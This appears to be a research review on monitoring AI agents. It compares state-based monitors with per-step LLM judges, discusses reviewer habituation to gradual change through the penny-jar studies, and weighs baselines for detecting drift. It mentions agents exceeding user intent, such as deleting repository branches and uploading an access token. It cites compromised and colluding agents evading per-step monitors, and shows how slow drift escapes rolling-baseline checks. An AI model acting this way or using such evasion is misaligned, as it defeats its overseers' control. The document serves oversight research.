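The terms cover an immediate violation, a violation after one more step at the mild level, and a violation after a step at the elevated level. The paper puts an agent's chance of a violation within five steps at 46.3% from the mild level. The chance from the critical level is lower, 29.5%, despite that level being more severe, because the matrix combines different kinds of tasks. Agents at the mild level were often doing research and communication tasks, where every run received a violation label.

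The researchers therefore made a separate matrix for each of four task types. In research and communication, an agent at the mild level had an 85.1% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and code debugging, the chance stayed below 5% whatever the agent's level. At each step, the monitor updates the state, looks up the chance of a violation for that type of task, and raises an alarm if the chance exceeds a threshold.

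Dhodapkar and Pishori also state that every agent will eventually commit a violation if it runs unsupervised for long enough. They attribute this to the rule that the first two values never decrease, but that rule isn't enough, since an agent that only reads public files would stay at the safe level forever. The result comes from the positive probabilities in the matrix. If an agent at the critical level has a 7% chance of a violation at every step, its chance of avoiding one for 100 steps is $0.93^{100}$, or less than 0.1%. Any model with a constant risk of violation and no way to return to a safer level would give the same result.

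The actual runs were short, and 171 of the 357 ended without a violation. The rate was 4% in system administration and 3% in code debugging. The researchers say the relevant figure is the risk within the expected length of a task. Their data can't show whether an agent that has worked safely for 1,000 steps still faces the same risk on the next one.

### How the monitor compared with single-step judges

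The 357 runs came from 40 simulated tasks, most of which the researchers ran several times with Claude Sonnet as the agent. On the 72 test runs, Claude Haiku, the LLM judge, decided at each step whether the action was a safety violation. It saw either no earlier steps or the three most recent actions. A simple program that looked for risky tools provided another comparison.

| Monitor | Detection rate (95% interval) | False-alarm rate (95% interval) |
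|---|---|---|
| Program looking for risky tools | 44.7% (30–60%) | 55.9% (39–71%) |
| LLM judge, one step | 52.6% (37–68%) | 38.2% (24–55%) |
| LLM judge, three steps | 57.9% (42–72%) | 47.1% (31–63%) |
| State-based monitor | 94.7% (83–99%) | 11.8% (5–27%) |

With the window, the judge caught two more bad runs but also flagged three more good ones. Neither difference is reliable with so few runs. The state-based monitor did far better than either judge and raised its alarms an average of 3.7 steps before the violation.

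This is weak evidence about what single-step checks miss, because the monitor and the judges had different tasks. The researchers labelled violations by applying their rules to the state, which the monitor also reads, while the judges had to use their own understanding of a safety violation. The labels don't depend on what an email contains, so a judge could reasonably approve a harmless one and still be marked wrong. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this labelling may overstate violations in communication tasks.

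The monitor also knew the type of task, which alone predicts most of the labels. All 100 research and communication runs had a violation label, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs. Only 6 of the other 157 runs did. A rule that flags every run of the first two types, without reading any steps, would catch 180 of the 186 violating runs (96.8%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 others (11.7%). These figures cover all 357 runs, but they are nearly the same as the monitor's results on the 72 test runs.

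A fairer test would compare good and bad runs of the same task type. In data handling, for example, a useful monitor would have to pick out the 20 runs without a violation, but Dhodapkar and Pishori don't report results by task type. The monitor typically raised its alarm at the mild level, which the agent in the example above reached just by saving a draft. An early warning is less useful if it comes before the agent has done anything that distinguishes a bad run from a good one.

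The researchers divided the runs by task type and outcome but didn't keep repeats of the same task together, so the monitor could have learned from other runs of the tasks it was tested on. Repeated runs are also likely to resemble each other, which would make the intervals in the table too narrow. Another 19 runs with Claude Haiku as the agent had similar violation rates, but the sample was small and used the same scenarios.

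The judges' narrow view alone therefore can't explain their failure. A three-step window covers a large part of a run that averages 8.3 steps, yet it made no clear difference. Mohammadi's experiment isolates the effect of missing evidence better, because each faulty run had a matching correct run and the labels didn't depend on a model's judgement.

### What per-step checks do well

Many serious mistakes happen in a single action. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its coding agents went beyond what users intended. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. In others, agents uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change the structure of a live database. Checking whether such an action was authorised might require seeing the user's request, but it wouldn't require assessing the agent's earlier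 steps together.

A per-step check can also make deliberate attacks less likely to succeed. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of agents fixing problems in shared code, with one compromised agent trying to carry out an attack. A small language model that judged each action in isolation cut the attack's success rate from 72% to 12%. The attacks followed fixed templates, so the monitor would probably do worse against an attacker that adapted to it.

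The same monitor made no difference when two agents worked together on an attack, which succeeded 30% of the time with or without it. Hagag and colleagues explain that each agent's actions can look harmless in isolation. But a monitor that kept a history did no better, since attacks succeeded 34% of the time against it, so a lack of memory can't be the whole explanation.

Per-step checks also take little compute. Suppose each step adds one unit of text to a run. Over 100 steps, a check on the current step alone reads 100 units, while a monitor that rereads the whole prefix each time reads $1 + 2 + \cdots + 100 = 5{,}050$ units. Keeping a small state, as Dhodapkar and Pishori do, avoids most of this rereading, but the designer has to decide in advance which facts will matter.

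A check on a proposed action can also prevent harm. *PASTABench* (2026) notes that reviews of whole runs usually come too late for that. An automated check also applies the same rule throughout a run, whereas a human reviewer might get used to what the agent is doing.

The monitor in *ORBIT* wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks. The agents recovered by retrying, and their success rate did not measurably fall. Raising the threshold removed the false blocks but let the single compromised agent succeed 30% of the time instead of 12%.

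The choice of which steps to check also matters. Some systems review only actions that change something, such as issuing a refund. *PolicyGuide* (2026) proves that even an ideal check preserves the required procedure only if the check runs at every point where the agent could first depart from it. For instance, an agent might tell a customer to take a forbidden step and then issue a valid refund. A check on the refund would come too late to undo the bad advice.

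## Whether reviewers get used to gradual change

A reviewer who can see every step of a run may still approve a bad one. Suppose a reviewer has already approved refunds 14, 18 and 23 days past the shop's limit, and the next request is 28 days past it. The reviewer has the policy and all the earlier decisions, but 28 days may look normal after that series because their standard has moved.

Trajectory-level monitoring depends on showing reviewers the history of the run, so it matters whether that history also makes them more lenient. A reviewer who lacks information needs to see more of the run, but one whose standard shifts with the agent's behaviour might do better seeing less.

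### A standard that follows the agent

A simple model shows how this could happen. The reviewer compares each new figure $x_t$ with a standard $s_t$ and objects if the gap is larger than some tolerance. After each decision, the standard moves part of the way towards the figure the reviewer has just seen:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + \alpha\,(x_t - s_t).$$

If $\alpha = 0$, the standard never moves. If $\alpha = 1$, the reviewer compares each figure only with the previous one.

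Suppose the standard starts at \$10 and moves halfway to each new figure ($\alpha = 0.5$), and the reviewer objects to gaps of more than \$1. If the figures rise from \$10 to \$14 in steps of 40 cents, the gap stays below 80 cents, so the reviewer never objects. If the figures stay at \$10 and then jump to \$14, the gap is \$4, then \$2, then \$1, so the reviewer objects twice and then accepts \$14. With a fixed standard of \$10, the reviewer would object to every figure above \$11 in both cases.

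Reviewers can also approve bad steps because they are bored, in a hurry or paid to say yes. In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, most testers let a dangerous command through even though there was no gradual build-up to it. To show that people get used to gradual change, an experiment has to compare how reviewers respond to the same bad step after different histories.

### The penny-jar experiments

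The best-known experiment of this kind failed a direct replication, so one of its two authors no longer supports it. Its results can't be treated as established, but its design is still useful, partly because of the other explanations it leaves open.

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, asked whether people accept cheating more readily when it grows slowly. They expected reviewers to compare new behaviour with what they had already accepted, and to accept anything close to it. Their example was an accountant who signs a client's accounts every year while the client stretches the law a little further each time.

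In Study 1, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar of pennies. Three practice pictures showed the true amounts to give them a sense of scale. The participants then guessed the value of 16 jars themselves. In the next 16 rounds, they approved or rejected an estimate shown with each picture. To approve one, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount. In the final 16 rounds, they did the same with estimates from other participants.

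The test took place in the middle phase, when the experimenters supplied the estimates. Reviewers knew only that an estimate might come from the experimenters or from another participant. Every jar held about \$10. For 38 of the reviewers, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached \$14 in round 11. For the other 38, the estimates stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to \$14. The last six rounds were the same for everyone.

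| Round | Money in the jar | Estimate, gradual group | Estimate, abrupt group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$10.01 | \$10.01 | \$10.01 |
| 3 | \$10.04 | \$10.84 | \$10.04 |
| 4 | \$10.01 | \$11.21 | \$10.01 |
| 7 | \$10.04 | \$12.44 | \$10.04 |
| 10 | \$9.99 | \$13.59 | \$9.99 |
| 11 | \$10.02 | \$14.02 | \$14.02 |
| 16 | \$10.03 | \$14.03 | \$14.03 |

Reviewers earned 4% of every estimate they approved and nothing for a rejection. The computer had a 10% chance of checking each decision, and took away \$5 if the reviewer had approved an estimate more than 10% off. Gino and Bazerman wanted this to resemble an auditor's position, since an auditor earns fees from the client but risks a penalty for approving too much.

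Over the last six rounds, reviewers in the gradual group approved 52% of the inflated estimates, against 24% in the abrupt group. With 38 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference is about 13 to 42 percentage points. Reviewers who had overestimated the jars in the first phase approved more estimates, but the difference between the groups remained after Gino and Bazerman adjusted for this.

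The pay makes these approvals hard to interpret. Approving a \$14 estimate earned 56 cents, while the expected penalty was 50 cents. A reviewer who knew the estimate was false therefore had no financial reason to reject it. Some of the approvals may have come from reviewers who noticed the estimate was false and approved it anyway.

In round 11, only 26% of the gradual group approved the first \$14 estimate, so ten rounds of slow increases had not led most of them to accept it. In round 12, the estimate was a cent lower and 61% approved it. This was the first time the estimate had stopped rising, so the jump in approvals would make sense if people compared each estimate with the one before. Gino and Bazerman suggest that reviewers may have tolerated a small breach, or become less sensitive as the breaches continued. The abrupt group changed too, from 3% approval in round 11 to 37% in round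 16. The gradual group's estimates had been outside the 10% range since round 4, but the paper reports approvals only from round 11 onwards, so it doesn't show when the group began to accept inflated estimates.

Three more studies tried to find out why the groups differed.

| Study | People | What reviewers earned | Approval after gradual change | Approval after abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
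| 1 | 76 | A share of approved estimates, minus penalties | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | The same | 43% | 12% |
| 3, paid by decision | 73 | The same | 56% | 32% |
| 3, flat fee | 75 | A fixed amount | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | \$1 for each correct verdict | 19% | 3% |

In Study 2, people reviewed estimates for 12 rounds and then guessed the value of the last four jars themselves. The gradual group guessed \$11.14 on average and the abrupt group \$10.23, which suggests that the rising estimates had changed what people believed about the jars. But the \$14 estimate was 26% higher than \$11.14, so a reviewer who believed a jar held \$11.14 should have rejected it. People may also have guessed slightly higher than they believed, because they earned 8% of their guess if it was within 10% of the true amount.

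In Study 3, Gino and Bazerman looked for signs that reviewers weren't aware of the change. After the reviewing task, participants completed 12 word fragments. One began with "fr" and could become "fraud" or "frame". The gradual group produced an average of 0.96 words related to dishonesty, and the abrupt group 1.34. The gradual group also decided faster, taking 5.63 seconds compared with 7.38 for the abrupt group. Gino and Bazerman took both results as evidence that gradual cheating partly escapes conscious notice. However, a sudden jump of \$4 could also make people stop and think about cheating, so the differences could come from extra alertness in the abrupt group rather than reduced awareness in the gradual group.

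Study 4 comes closest to a monitor's job, because reviewers earned money only for being right. They approved far fewer inflated estimates, and the gap between the groups shrank to 16 points. Even if the result is taken at face value, these reviewers rejected about four in five bad estimates after a gradual build-up.

None of the four studies included reviewers who judged the \$14 estimates without seeing earlier ones. Such a group would have shown whether gradual change made people lenient or abrupt change made them strict. The gradual group had also seen seven estimates outside the permitted range before round 11, while the abrupt group had seen none. The number of out-of-range estimates could therefore have affected reviewers' judgments more than the slow rise did.

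The gradual group may also have been behaving reasonably. It's hard to value a pile of pennies from a photograph, so someone who is unsure may sensibly treat earlier estimates as evidence. A slow rise never contradicts their impression badly enough to make them distrust the source. This is less likely when the reviewer can look up the right answer. A person checking refunds against a written maximum doesn't need earlier refunds to learn what the maximum is. If the policy allows "reasonable exceptions" instead, the reviewer is more likely to rely on earlier refunds, as the group may have relied on earlier estimates.

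### The failed replication

On the website Many Co-Authors, researchers who published with Gino report who collected the data for their joint papers. Bazerman reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies in the penny-jar paper. He also said he never had access to the raw data and doesn't have the data needed to reproduce the published results.

In a statement last updated in February 2025, Bazerman wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of "a representative study" from the paper, and that it didn't confirm the original results. He has lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stands by them. He doesn't specify which study the replication repeated, how many people took part or how large the difference between the groups was.

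These details would affect what the failed replication means. A large replication that found almost no difference would be strong evidence against an effect close to the original 28 points, while a small one might not rule out a modest effect. Neither would prove that people never get used to gradual change. But the failure does remove the main reason to believe this experiment showed that they do. The other three studies can't replace it as evidence, because Bazerman has withdrawn his support for the paper's claims as a whole.

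Gino has separately faced accusations of fabricating data in at least four studies, which she denies. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025 (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). In November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight claims in Gino's lawsuit against the university (Chavez, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*, 2026). There is no known official finding about the penny-jar paper. The reasons not to rely on it are the failed replication and the missing data.

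### Auditors who did not react

Professional auditors are a better match for people who monitor agents than students looking at jars. Rose, Rose and colleagues (2021), in *Why financial executives do bad things*, asked auditors to evaluate financial executives' decisions. They varied the tone that the chief financial officer set and whether the decisions followed a "slippery slope", a progression from minor indiscretions to misreporting earnings.

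The auditors were as concerned about executives who had worked up to the misconduct gradually as about those who hadn't, which suggests that the auditors didn't get used to it. They did assess a higher risk of fraud when the chief financial officer set a negative tone, so they weren't ignoring what they read about the company.

This counts against the idea that professional reviewers readily become more lenient, but it isn't reassuring, because a history of small indiscretions is a warning sign and it didn't make the auditors more suspicious. Their attention to tone may not have helped them much. In a companion study, executives were willing to misreport under a chief financial officer who was kind to employees and relaxed about earnings, whether or not there was a slippery slope. A negative tone didn't make it easier for executives to move from minor indiscretions to misreporting.

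Another difference is that Rose and colleagues compared cases with and without a slippery slope, while Gino and Bazerman's jar study compared a gradual change with an abrupt one. A null result in one therefore doesn't directly contradict a positive result in the other.

Köbis and colleagues also compared gradual and abrupt routes into corruption in bribery experiments. Their participants chose whether to take part in the bribery themselves, so the results can't show how a reviewer would respond.

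### When bad cases become rare

Other research does show people's standards shifting, though not in the direction the penny-jar experiments suggested. In experiments by Levari and colleagues (2018), participants saw coloured dots one at a time and called each one blue or purple. For some participants, blue dots became steadily rarer, until they made up as few as 6% of the total. These participants began to call more of the in-between dots blue. Albrecht and Spektor (2025) report in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that the shift persisted despite warnings, explanations and payments for staying consistent. It also appeared when people judged how trustworthy a face looked or whether something was immoral.

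One explanation is range-frequency theory, which says that people judge things relative to what else they have seen. In a simple version, the judgement is

$$J = wR + (1 - w)F.$$

$R$ is the item's position between the lowest and highest values the person has seen, on a scale from 0 to 1. $F$ is the share of items seen that rank below it, and $w$ sets the weight of each.

Suppose the dots run from 0 for pure purple to 100 for pure blue. A dot at 50 always lies halfway along the range, so $R = 0.5$. $F$ is 0.5 when half the dots are on the purple side and rises to 0.94 when 94% of them are. With $R$ and $F$ weighted equally, $J$ rises from 0.5 to 0.72, so the same dot looks bluer. Levari later found that adding more extreme examples of the rare colour reduced or removed the effect, as the theory predicts.

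A reviewer who watches a well-behaved agent is in a similar position, since bad steps are rare. If the result carries over, this reviewer would slowly become stricter and raise more false alarms. A drifting agent makes bad steps more common, so the theory might predict that borderline steps would start to look mild. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments with dots changed how often blue appeared, while a drifting agent's steps also get worse.

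The theory doesn't explain the penny-jar results either. In round 11, \$14 was the highest estimate either group had seen, so $R$ and $F$ were both 1 for everyone, whatever the weights. If people judged an estimate only by its place among all those they had seen, the two groups should have reacted the same way. A difference between them would need another cause, such as people comparing each estimate with the one before it.

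Albrecht and Spektor cite work by Lyu and colleagues (2021), which suggests that people widen the rare category mainly when nobody tells them whether their answers were right. With feedback, the effect can reverse, and a reviewer of agents would then miss more violations. Reviewers may never learn which of their approvals were mistakes, so the result without feedback probably fits them better. The effect also depends on what people are judging, since researchers have found it in some judgements of body size but not in others.

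The human evidence doesn't support a general rule that reviewers get used to gradual wrongdoing. People's standards can change, but in the best-supported example, reviewers become stricter as bad cases disappear.

### What could move an AI judge's standard

A per-step judge that sees only the current step can't get used to gradual change within a run, because it has no memory of earlier steps. But the system's standard still drifts if staff keep raising the judge's threshold in response to complaints about false alarms.

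Reading the history could affect a judge in several ways. It might treat the agent's earlier decisions as examples of what the shop allows, or accept the agent's own account of why each exception was fair. If the history includes the judge's previous verdicts, the judge might approve 28 days because it has already approved 23. A person may feel a similar pressure to be consistent, but with a language model the operator can easily remove that pressure by leaving out the old verdicts.

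Albrecht and Spektor tested an LSTM, not an LLM judge. An LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a short memory of it. The reported version had a single memory unit and processed five numbers at a time. It learned to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into two categories, above and below 0.5. In the first half of the training data, both categories were equally common. In the second half, only 10% of the numbers were above 0.5.

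When Albrecht and Spektor tested the network on data where one category was rare, it found only 61% of the rare items and almost never mistook a common item for a rare one. The people who watched the dots had put too many items in the rare category. Albrecht and Spektor conclude that the network moved in the opposite direction because training to minimise errors rewards guessing the common category.

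The network's standard may not have moved at all. Albrecht and Spektor used a formula that gives each number a probability of belonging to the rare category, which is close to one half near the boundary. If they drew the labels with these probabilities, about 62 of the 1,000 test items would lie below 0.5 but carry the rare label by chance. A network with its boundary fixed at exactly 0.5 would miss all of those and find about 60% of the rare items, almost the same as the reported figure. The test set had 161 rare items, which fits this explanation, because a strict cut-off at 0.5 would have given only about 100.

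In either case, the network didn't widen the rare category as people do. But its inputs were single numbers and it had no instructions, so we can infer very little from it about a large language model that reads a refund policy and a record of an agent's actions. The network was also never given a series that got steadily worse.

There is more direct evidence that surrounding text can sway an LLM judge. When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect the verdict, so researchers often run the comparison again with the order reversed. Anthropic's monitor flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the agent's reasoning, though that effect may not involve gradual change. Some agents also continue the drift in a transcript they take over, but continuing a transcript is a different task from judging it.

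Dhodapkar and Pishori gave a judge three steps of context, but they didn't compare gradual with abrupt histories, so their study doesn't show whether reviewers get used to gradual change. Mohammadi's judge did much better with the full run, so a long history doesn't always make a judge lenient. But those runs each contained a single inserted fault, which a judge could find by comparing it with the correct steps around it. In a gradual run, the surrounding steps are part of the drift.

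No published experiment appears to have compared how LLM judges rate the same bad steps after a gradual history and after an abrupt one. Until someone runs that comparison, the claim that LLM judges get used to gradual change is only a plausible guess.

### An experiment that would answer the question

The refund agent provides suitable material. Each test run would contain ten refund decisions followed by six final ones. The policy would allow refunds up to 14 days past the normal limit, and each of the final refunds would be 28 days past it, so every one would be a clear violation. Only the first ten decisions would differ:

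- In the gradual history, the refunds creep from 0 to 25 days past the limit.
- In the abrupt history, all ten refunds are within the limit.
- In the shuffled history, the refunds are the same as in the gradual one but come in random order.

The shuffled history helps separate the effect of a slow rise from the effect of exposure to earlier violations, which the penny-jar design can't do. If judges approve the final refunds equally often after the gradual and shuffled histories, the slow rise adds nothing to the effect of exposure.

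Each judge would have the written policy and decide whether the current refund complied with it. Some would see only that refund, some would also see the three before it, and others would see the whole history. If judges adjust their standard to what they have read, their decisions should differ between these groups.

| What the judge sees | Difference between gradual and abrupt histories |
|---|---|
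| Current refund only | None, because the input is identical |
| Current refund and the previous three | Possible for the first three final refunds, none from the fourth |
| Full history | Possible for all six |

A judge shown each refund with the three before it sees only final refunds from the fourth final one onward. A difference from that point on would therefore mean that something else in the set-up was wrong.

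Judges that see only the current refund also provide the comparison group missing from the penny-jar studies. Let $a_{\text{none}}$ be their approval rate for the final refunds, and $a_{\text{grad}}$ and $a_{\text{abr}}$ the rates for judges with the full gradual or abrupt history. The difference between the two histories splits into two parts:

$$a_{\text{grad}} - a_{\text{abr}} = (a_{\text{grad}} - a_{\text{none}}) + (a_{\text{none}} - a_{\text{abr}}).$$

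Suppose judges approve 20% of the final refunds when they see no history, 35% after a gradual history and 15% after an abrupt one. Of the 20-point difference between the gradual and abrupt histories, 15 points come from leniency after gradual change and 5 from extra strictness after sudden change. If the rates were 20%, 20% and 0%, the difference would still be 20 points, but the gradual history would not have made judges more lenient.

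The experiment also needs runs that end with acceptable refunds. Without these, a judge that rejected more refunds of every kind would look like a better monitor. Scores from 0 to 100 would be more informative than approvals, because researchers could calculate the AUC for each history. If the AUC stayed the same while approvals rose, the judge could still tell good refunds from bad ones as well as before, and an operator might correct the problem by changing the threshold. A lower AUC would mean that the history had made the judge worse at telling them apart.

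Two variations on the main test would help identify the cause. One would add the agent's reasons for each refund or the judge's previous verdicts, both of which the main test should leave out of the record. The other would replace the policy's 14-day maximum with "reasonable exceptions". Judges will probably apply a number more consistently than a word like "reasonable", but human experts would first have to agree on which refunds were acceptable under the reworded policy.

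The test would be cheap enough to run at a useful size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 50% and 40%, researchers would need about 390 separate runs for each history. Asking the same judge about one run 390 times couldn't replace these, because the answers would all depend on the details of that run. By comparison, a study with 38 people in each group, and answers as spread out as those in Study 1, could reliably detect only differences of about 21 points or more.

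Human reviewers could judge the same runs, with payment for correct verdicts and no feedback until the end. Because people can't forget refunds they have already seen, each reviewer would have to see only one type of history, and those in the group without a history would judge a single refund each. This would cost much more than testing language models, but it would test people on the actual work of supervising agents instead of on the jar of pennies.

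## Choosing what to compare behaviour against

A human reviewer's standard may shift unintentionally. The designer of an automated monitor decides what it compares behaviour against and whether that reference can shift. Six references are common, and each misses some drift and flags some legitimate change.

| Reference | What goes in | Drift it catches | Drift it absorbs | Legitimate change it may flag |
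|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous step | The latest two steps | Sudden jumps | Any slow change | A switch to the next subtask |
| Rolling baseline | An average of recent steps | Jumps, and slow change that is fast enough for the window | Slower change, and any jump once it fills the window | A new phase of work, until the window catches up |
| First steps of the run | A fixed sample from the start | Slow or sudden movement away from the start | Faults present from the start | Normal progress from one phase to another |
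| Healthy runs | A sample of runs that people have checked | Unusual behaviour, even at the first step | Faults common in the sample | Valid but unfamiliar tasks |
| Written standard | A rule or a description of good behaviour | Any departure from what the text covers | Whatever the text omits or leaves vague | Sensible exceptions that its author didn't foresee |
| Fresh re-run | The same decision by a copy without the accumulated history | Change that the history caused | Faults the agent has without any history | Decisions based on what the agent learned during the run |

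### The penny-jar estimates as a test series

The estimates in Gino and Bazerman's first penny-jar study show how much the choice of reference matters. This example uses only the published schedule of estimates, so it doesn't depend on the paper's claims about reviewers, which failed to replicate. In the gradual schedule, the estimates rise from \$10.01 to \$14.02 over eleven rounds, while the jar holds about \$10. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever an estimate is more than 10% above its reference.

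A monitor that compares against the previous estimate never raises an alarm, because the largest rise, from \$10.37 to \$10.84, is 4.5%. For a monitor that compares against the first estimate, the difference is 8.3% in round 3 and 12.0% in round 4, when it raises its first alarm. A monitor that compares against the true amount also raises its first alarm in round 4.

| Reference | Alarms, gradual schedule | Alarms, abrupt schedule |
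|---|---|---|
| Previous estimate | None | Round 11 |
| Mean of the previous three | None | Rounds 11–13 |
| Mean of the previous five | Rounds 6–9 | Rounds 11–14 |
| Mean of all earlier estimates | Rounds 6–16 | Rounds 11–16 |
| First estimate | Rounds 4–16 | Rounds 11–16 |
| True amount | Rounds 4–16 | Rounds 11–16 |

On the abrupt schedule, every monitor raises an alarm in round 11. A developer who tested them only on sudden changes might think they were equally good.

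The results for rolling baselines follow from a short formula. If behaviour moves by $\delta$ at every step and the baseline is the mean of the previous $n$ steps, the gap between the two is

$$\frac{\delta\,(n+1)}{2}.$$

If the estimate rises by about 40 cents a round, its gap from the baseline stays at about 80 cents for a window of three rounds and \$1.20 for a window of five, however long the drift continues. Only the longer window produces a gap above 10%, and its alarms eventually stop. By round 10, the baseline has reached \$12.41 and the alarm threshold is \$1.24, so the estimate can keep rising at the same rate without an alarm.

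*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of methods for detecting change in data streams, also describes a growing window, which keeps its starting point and adds each new item. If behaviour drifts steadily by $\delta$ per step, the gap between current behaviour and the reference at step $t$ is $\delta t/2$ for a growing window and $\delta(t-1)$ for a fixed first step. The growing window therefore detects slow drift, but later than the fixed first step does.

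### References that move with the agent

A longer window absorbs less of a slow drift, but if the monitor also averages current behaviour over that length of time, it becomes less sensitive to short bursts. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes this trade-off in programs that compare two windows of data, where small windows are better at catching sudden changes but may miss gradual ones, and large windows may miss rapid changes.

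*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) compares a rolling baseline with a frozen one in a simulation where a program chose among six tools for 300 steps. After step 50, safe tools gradually fell from 75% to 15% of its choices, while tools with intermediate risk rose from 20% to 75%. None of the tools was forbidden, so a check for forbidden tools could never raise an alarm.

The score based on a 30-step rolling window peaked at 0.388 at step 261 and fell to 0.270 by the end, although the program was still moving away from its original behaviour. Fernandez attributes the fall to the baseline adapting to the drift. The score based on the frozen first 50 steps reached 0.217 at the end.

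The rolling score was therefore still higher than the frozen score when the simulation ended. Their sizes can't be compared directly, because the frozen score combined the change in tool use with a risk rating and a measure of delegation, and Fernandez smoothed the total. The simulation shows the rolling score starting to fall, but not that the frozen baseline would have given an earlier warning.

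In another scenario, the program passed work down longer and longer chains of agents. The frozen score ended at 0.389 and the rolling score at 0.201. But the rolling monitor received only tool frequencies and no information about delegation, so this result is weak evidence about the choice of baseline.

### Problems with using the start of a run

A fixed baseline taken from a run's first steps doesn't shift with later drift, but behaviour in those steps may already be bad. In the penny-jar schedule, a monitor that started in round 6 would use \$12.00 as its baseline and raise its first alarm in round 9. If it started in round 8, its baseline would be \$12.79 and it would never raise an alarm, because the highest later estimate, \$14.03, is only 9.7% higher. A monitor that compared estimates with the true amount would raise an alarm immediately in both cases.

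Some agents change very early. The *ContextEcho* benchmark (2026) measures changes in an agent's persona, its characteristic way of responding, during long coding sessions. It compares a model's answers after a real session history with its answers after the same amount of filler text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already showed a gap of 0.68 on the benchmark's scale at step 1. Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap at step 5 but reached 0.68 by step 25. Opus 4.1 showed no clear drift within 1,500 steps. A baseline from the first 50 steps would have suited Opus 4.1, but for both Sonnet models it would have included behaviour that had already drifted.

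An agent may also behave badly from the start if it takes over a record that already shows drift, as several did in Menon and colleagues' trading simulation. And a conversation that declines from its first turn has no period of good behaviour to compare against.

The start may also be too short to measure. Suppose an agent uses a certain tool in 20% of its steps. If the steps are independent, the standard error of the measured share is

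$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{n}},$$

which is about 13 percentage points after 10 steps and 6 after 50. A monitor with only 10 steps can barely distinguish a normal start from a drifted one. Collecting 50 steps gives a better estimate, but short runs like those in Dhodapkar and Pishori's study would mostly end before the baseline was ready.

Drift can begin before a monitor is able to raise an alarm. One monitor in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) fills a window of 20 turns and then ignores the first 20 window values, so it can't raise an alarm before turn 40. The first scheduled change in its test came at turn 34.

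An agent's behaviour may also change because the task calls for it. A coding agent might begin by reading files, then edit them, and finally run tests. Its tool use at the end would differ from its tool use at the start even if it did everything right, so comparing the two could raise a false alarm. A monitor can avoid some of these false alarms by measuring something that should stay constant, such as whether the agent edits only the files the user allowed.

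### Healthy runs

A set of healthy runs can show what each phase of a task normally looks like, and it is available from the first step. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose such a reference for AI agents at financial institutions. A program converts the agent's written reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average vector over a set of validated runs becomes the reference, $\mathbf{g}$. The monitor then calculates the average for recent runs, $\mathbf{p}$, and measures

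$$D = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{p}}{\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert}.$$

$D$ is 0 when the two averages point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

For the highest-risk agents, Narayanan and Nagaraj require at least 500 validated examples covering the agent's normal tasks and known edge cases. People must review at least 10% of them and mark the reasoning as acceptable. With 500 examples, that could leave 450 without human review, so a common fault could still become part of the reference.

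The threshold also has to allow for uncertainty in both averages. With 500 examples in the reference and 100 recent runs, the variance of the difference is proportional to $1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012$. A common shortcut is to measure how much two halves of the reference examples differ, which gives only $1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008$. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, a threshold based on this shortcut flagged healthy high-risk agents about 90% of the time, against a target of 5%. They fixed this by drawing random samples of 500 and 100 from the validated examples and setting the threshold from the differences between those. The simulation used artificial vectors and no language model, so it tests the arithmetic but not whether changes in written reasoning reveal bad behaviour.

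This monitor checks for drift across many runs. If one run in 100 goes badly wrong, the average barely changes. To catch drift within a run, a monitor would have to compare that run's latest steps with the same phase of healthy runs.

### A fresh copy

A fresh re-run tests what the agent would do now without its accumulated history. For the refund agent, the monitor could give only the original policy and the current customer's request to another copy of the model. If the copy refuses a refund requested 28 days past the limit and the working agent approves it, the history may have changed the decision. Arike and colleagues used a related comparison when they scored each trading agent against an undisturbed run.

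Deciding what to remove is the difficult part. The copy still needs any instructions the user has added and any facts the agent has found, such as proof that the customer was in hospital. Without them, it may disagree with a correct decision. It also has to run in a simulated environment so it doesn't issue a second refund.

A monitor needs several comparisons, because a model can give different answers to the same request. In an early trial of *ContextEcho* with five prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a gap of 0.60 at step 1. With 25 prompts, the gap was 0.24, which was not distinguishable from zero. Repeating the comparison at every step would take a lot of compute, so a monitor might reserve it for important actions or for cases where a check that needs less compute has raised an alarm.

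A fresh copy also shares the agent's original weaknesses. If both would approve any refund for a customer who sounds upset, the comparison shows no drift.

### Written standards

A written standard needs no warm-up period and doesn't change as the agent's behaviour changes. It can also show that the task is over. In one run that He and colleagues describe, an agent finished setting a computer's volume at step 4 but carried on with plausible confirmation steps. Their monitor raised an alarm at step 6.

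How well a written standard works can depend heavily on its wording. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that compares text with short sentences called anchors. Some anchors describe good habits, and others describe mistakes the user has already pointed out. The score is the text's average similarity to the three closest good anchors minus its average similarity to the three closest bad ones.

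When the anchors were general maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", the AUC was 0.51. It rose to 0.79 when Wang rewrote them as descriptions of concrete actions, such as checking a new version of a website by loading the live page. Later changes raised it to 0.92, but Wang had added anchors based on prompts the system had misjudged in the same test. Wang also reports an AUC of 0.83 on prompts from real sessions in the paper's abstract, but defers the results to a later version in the section describing that test.

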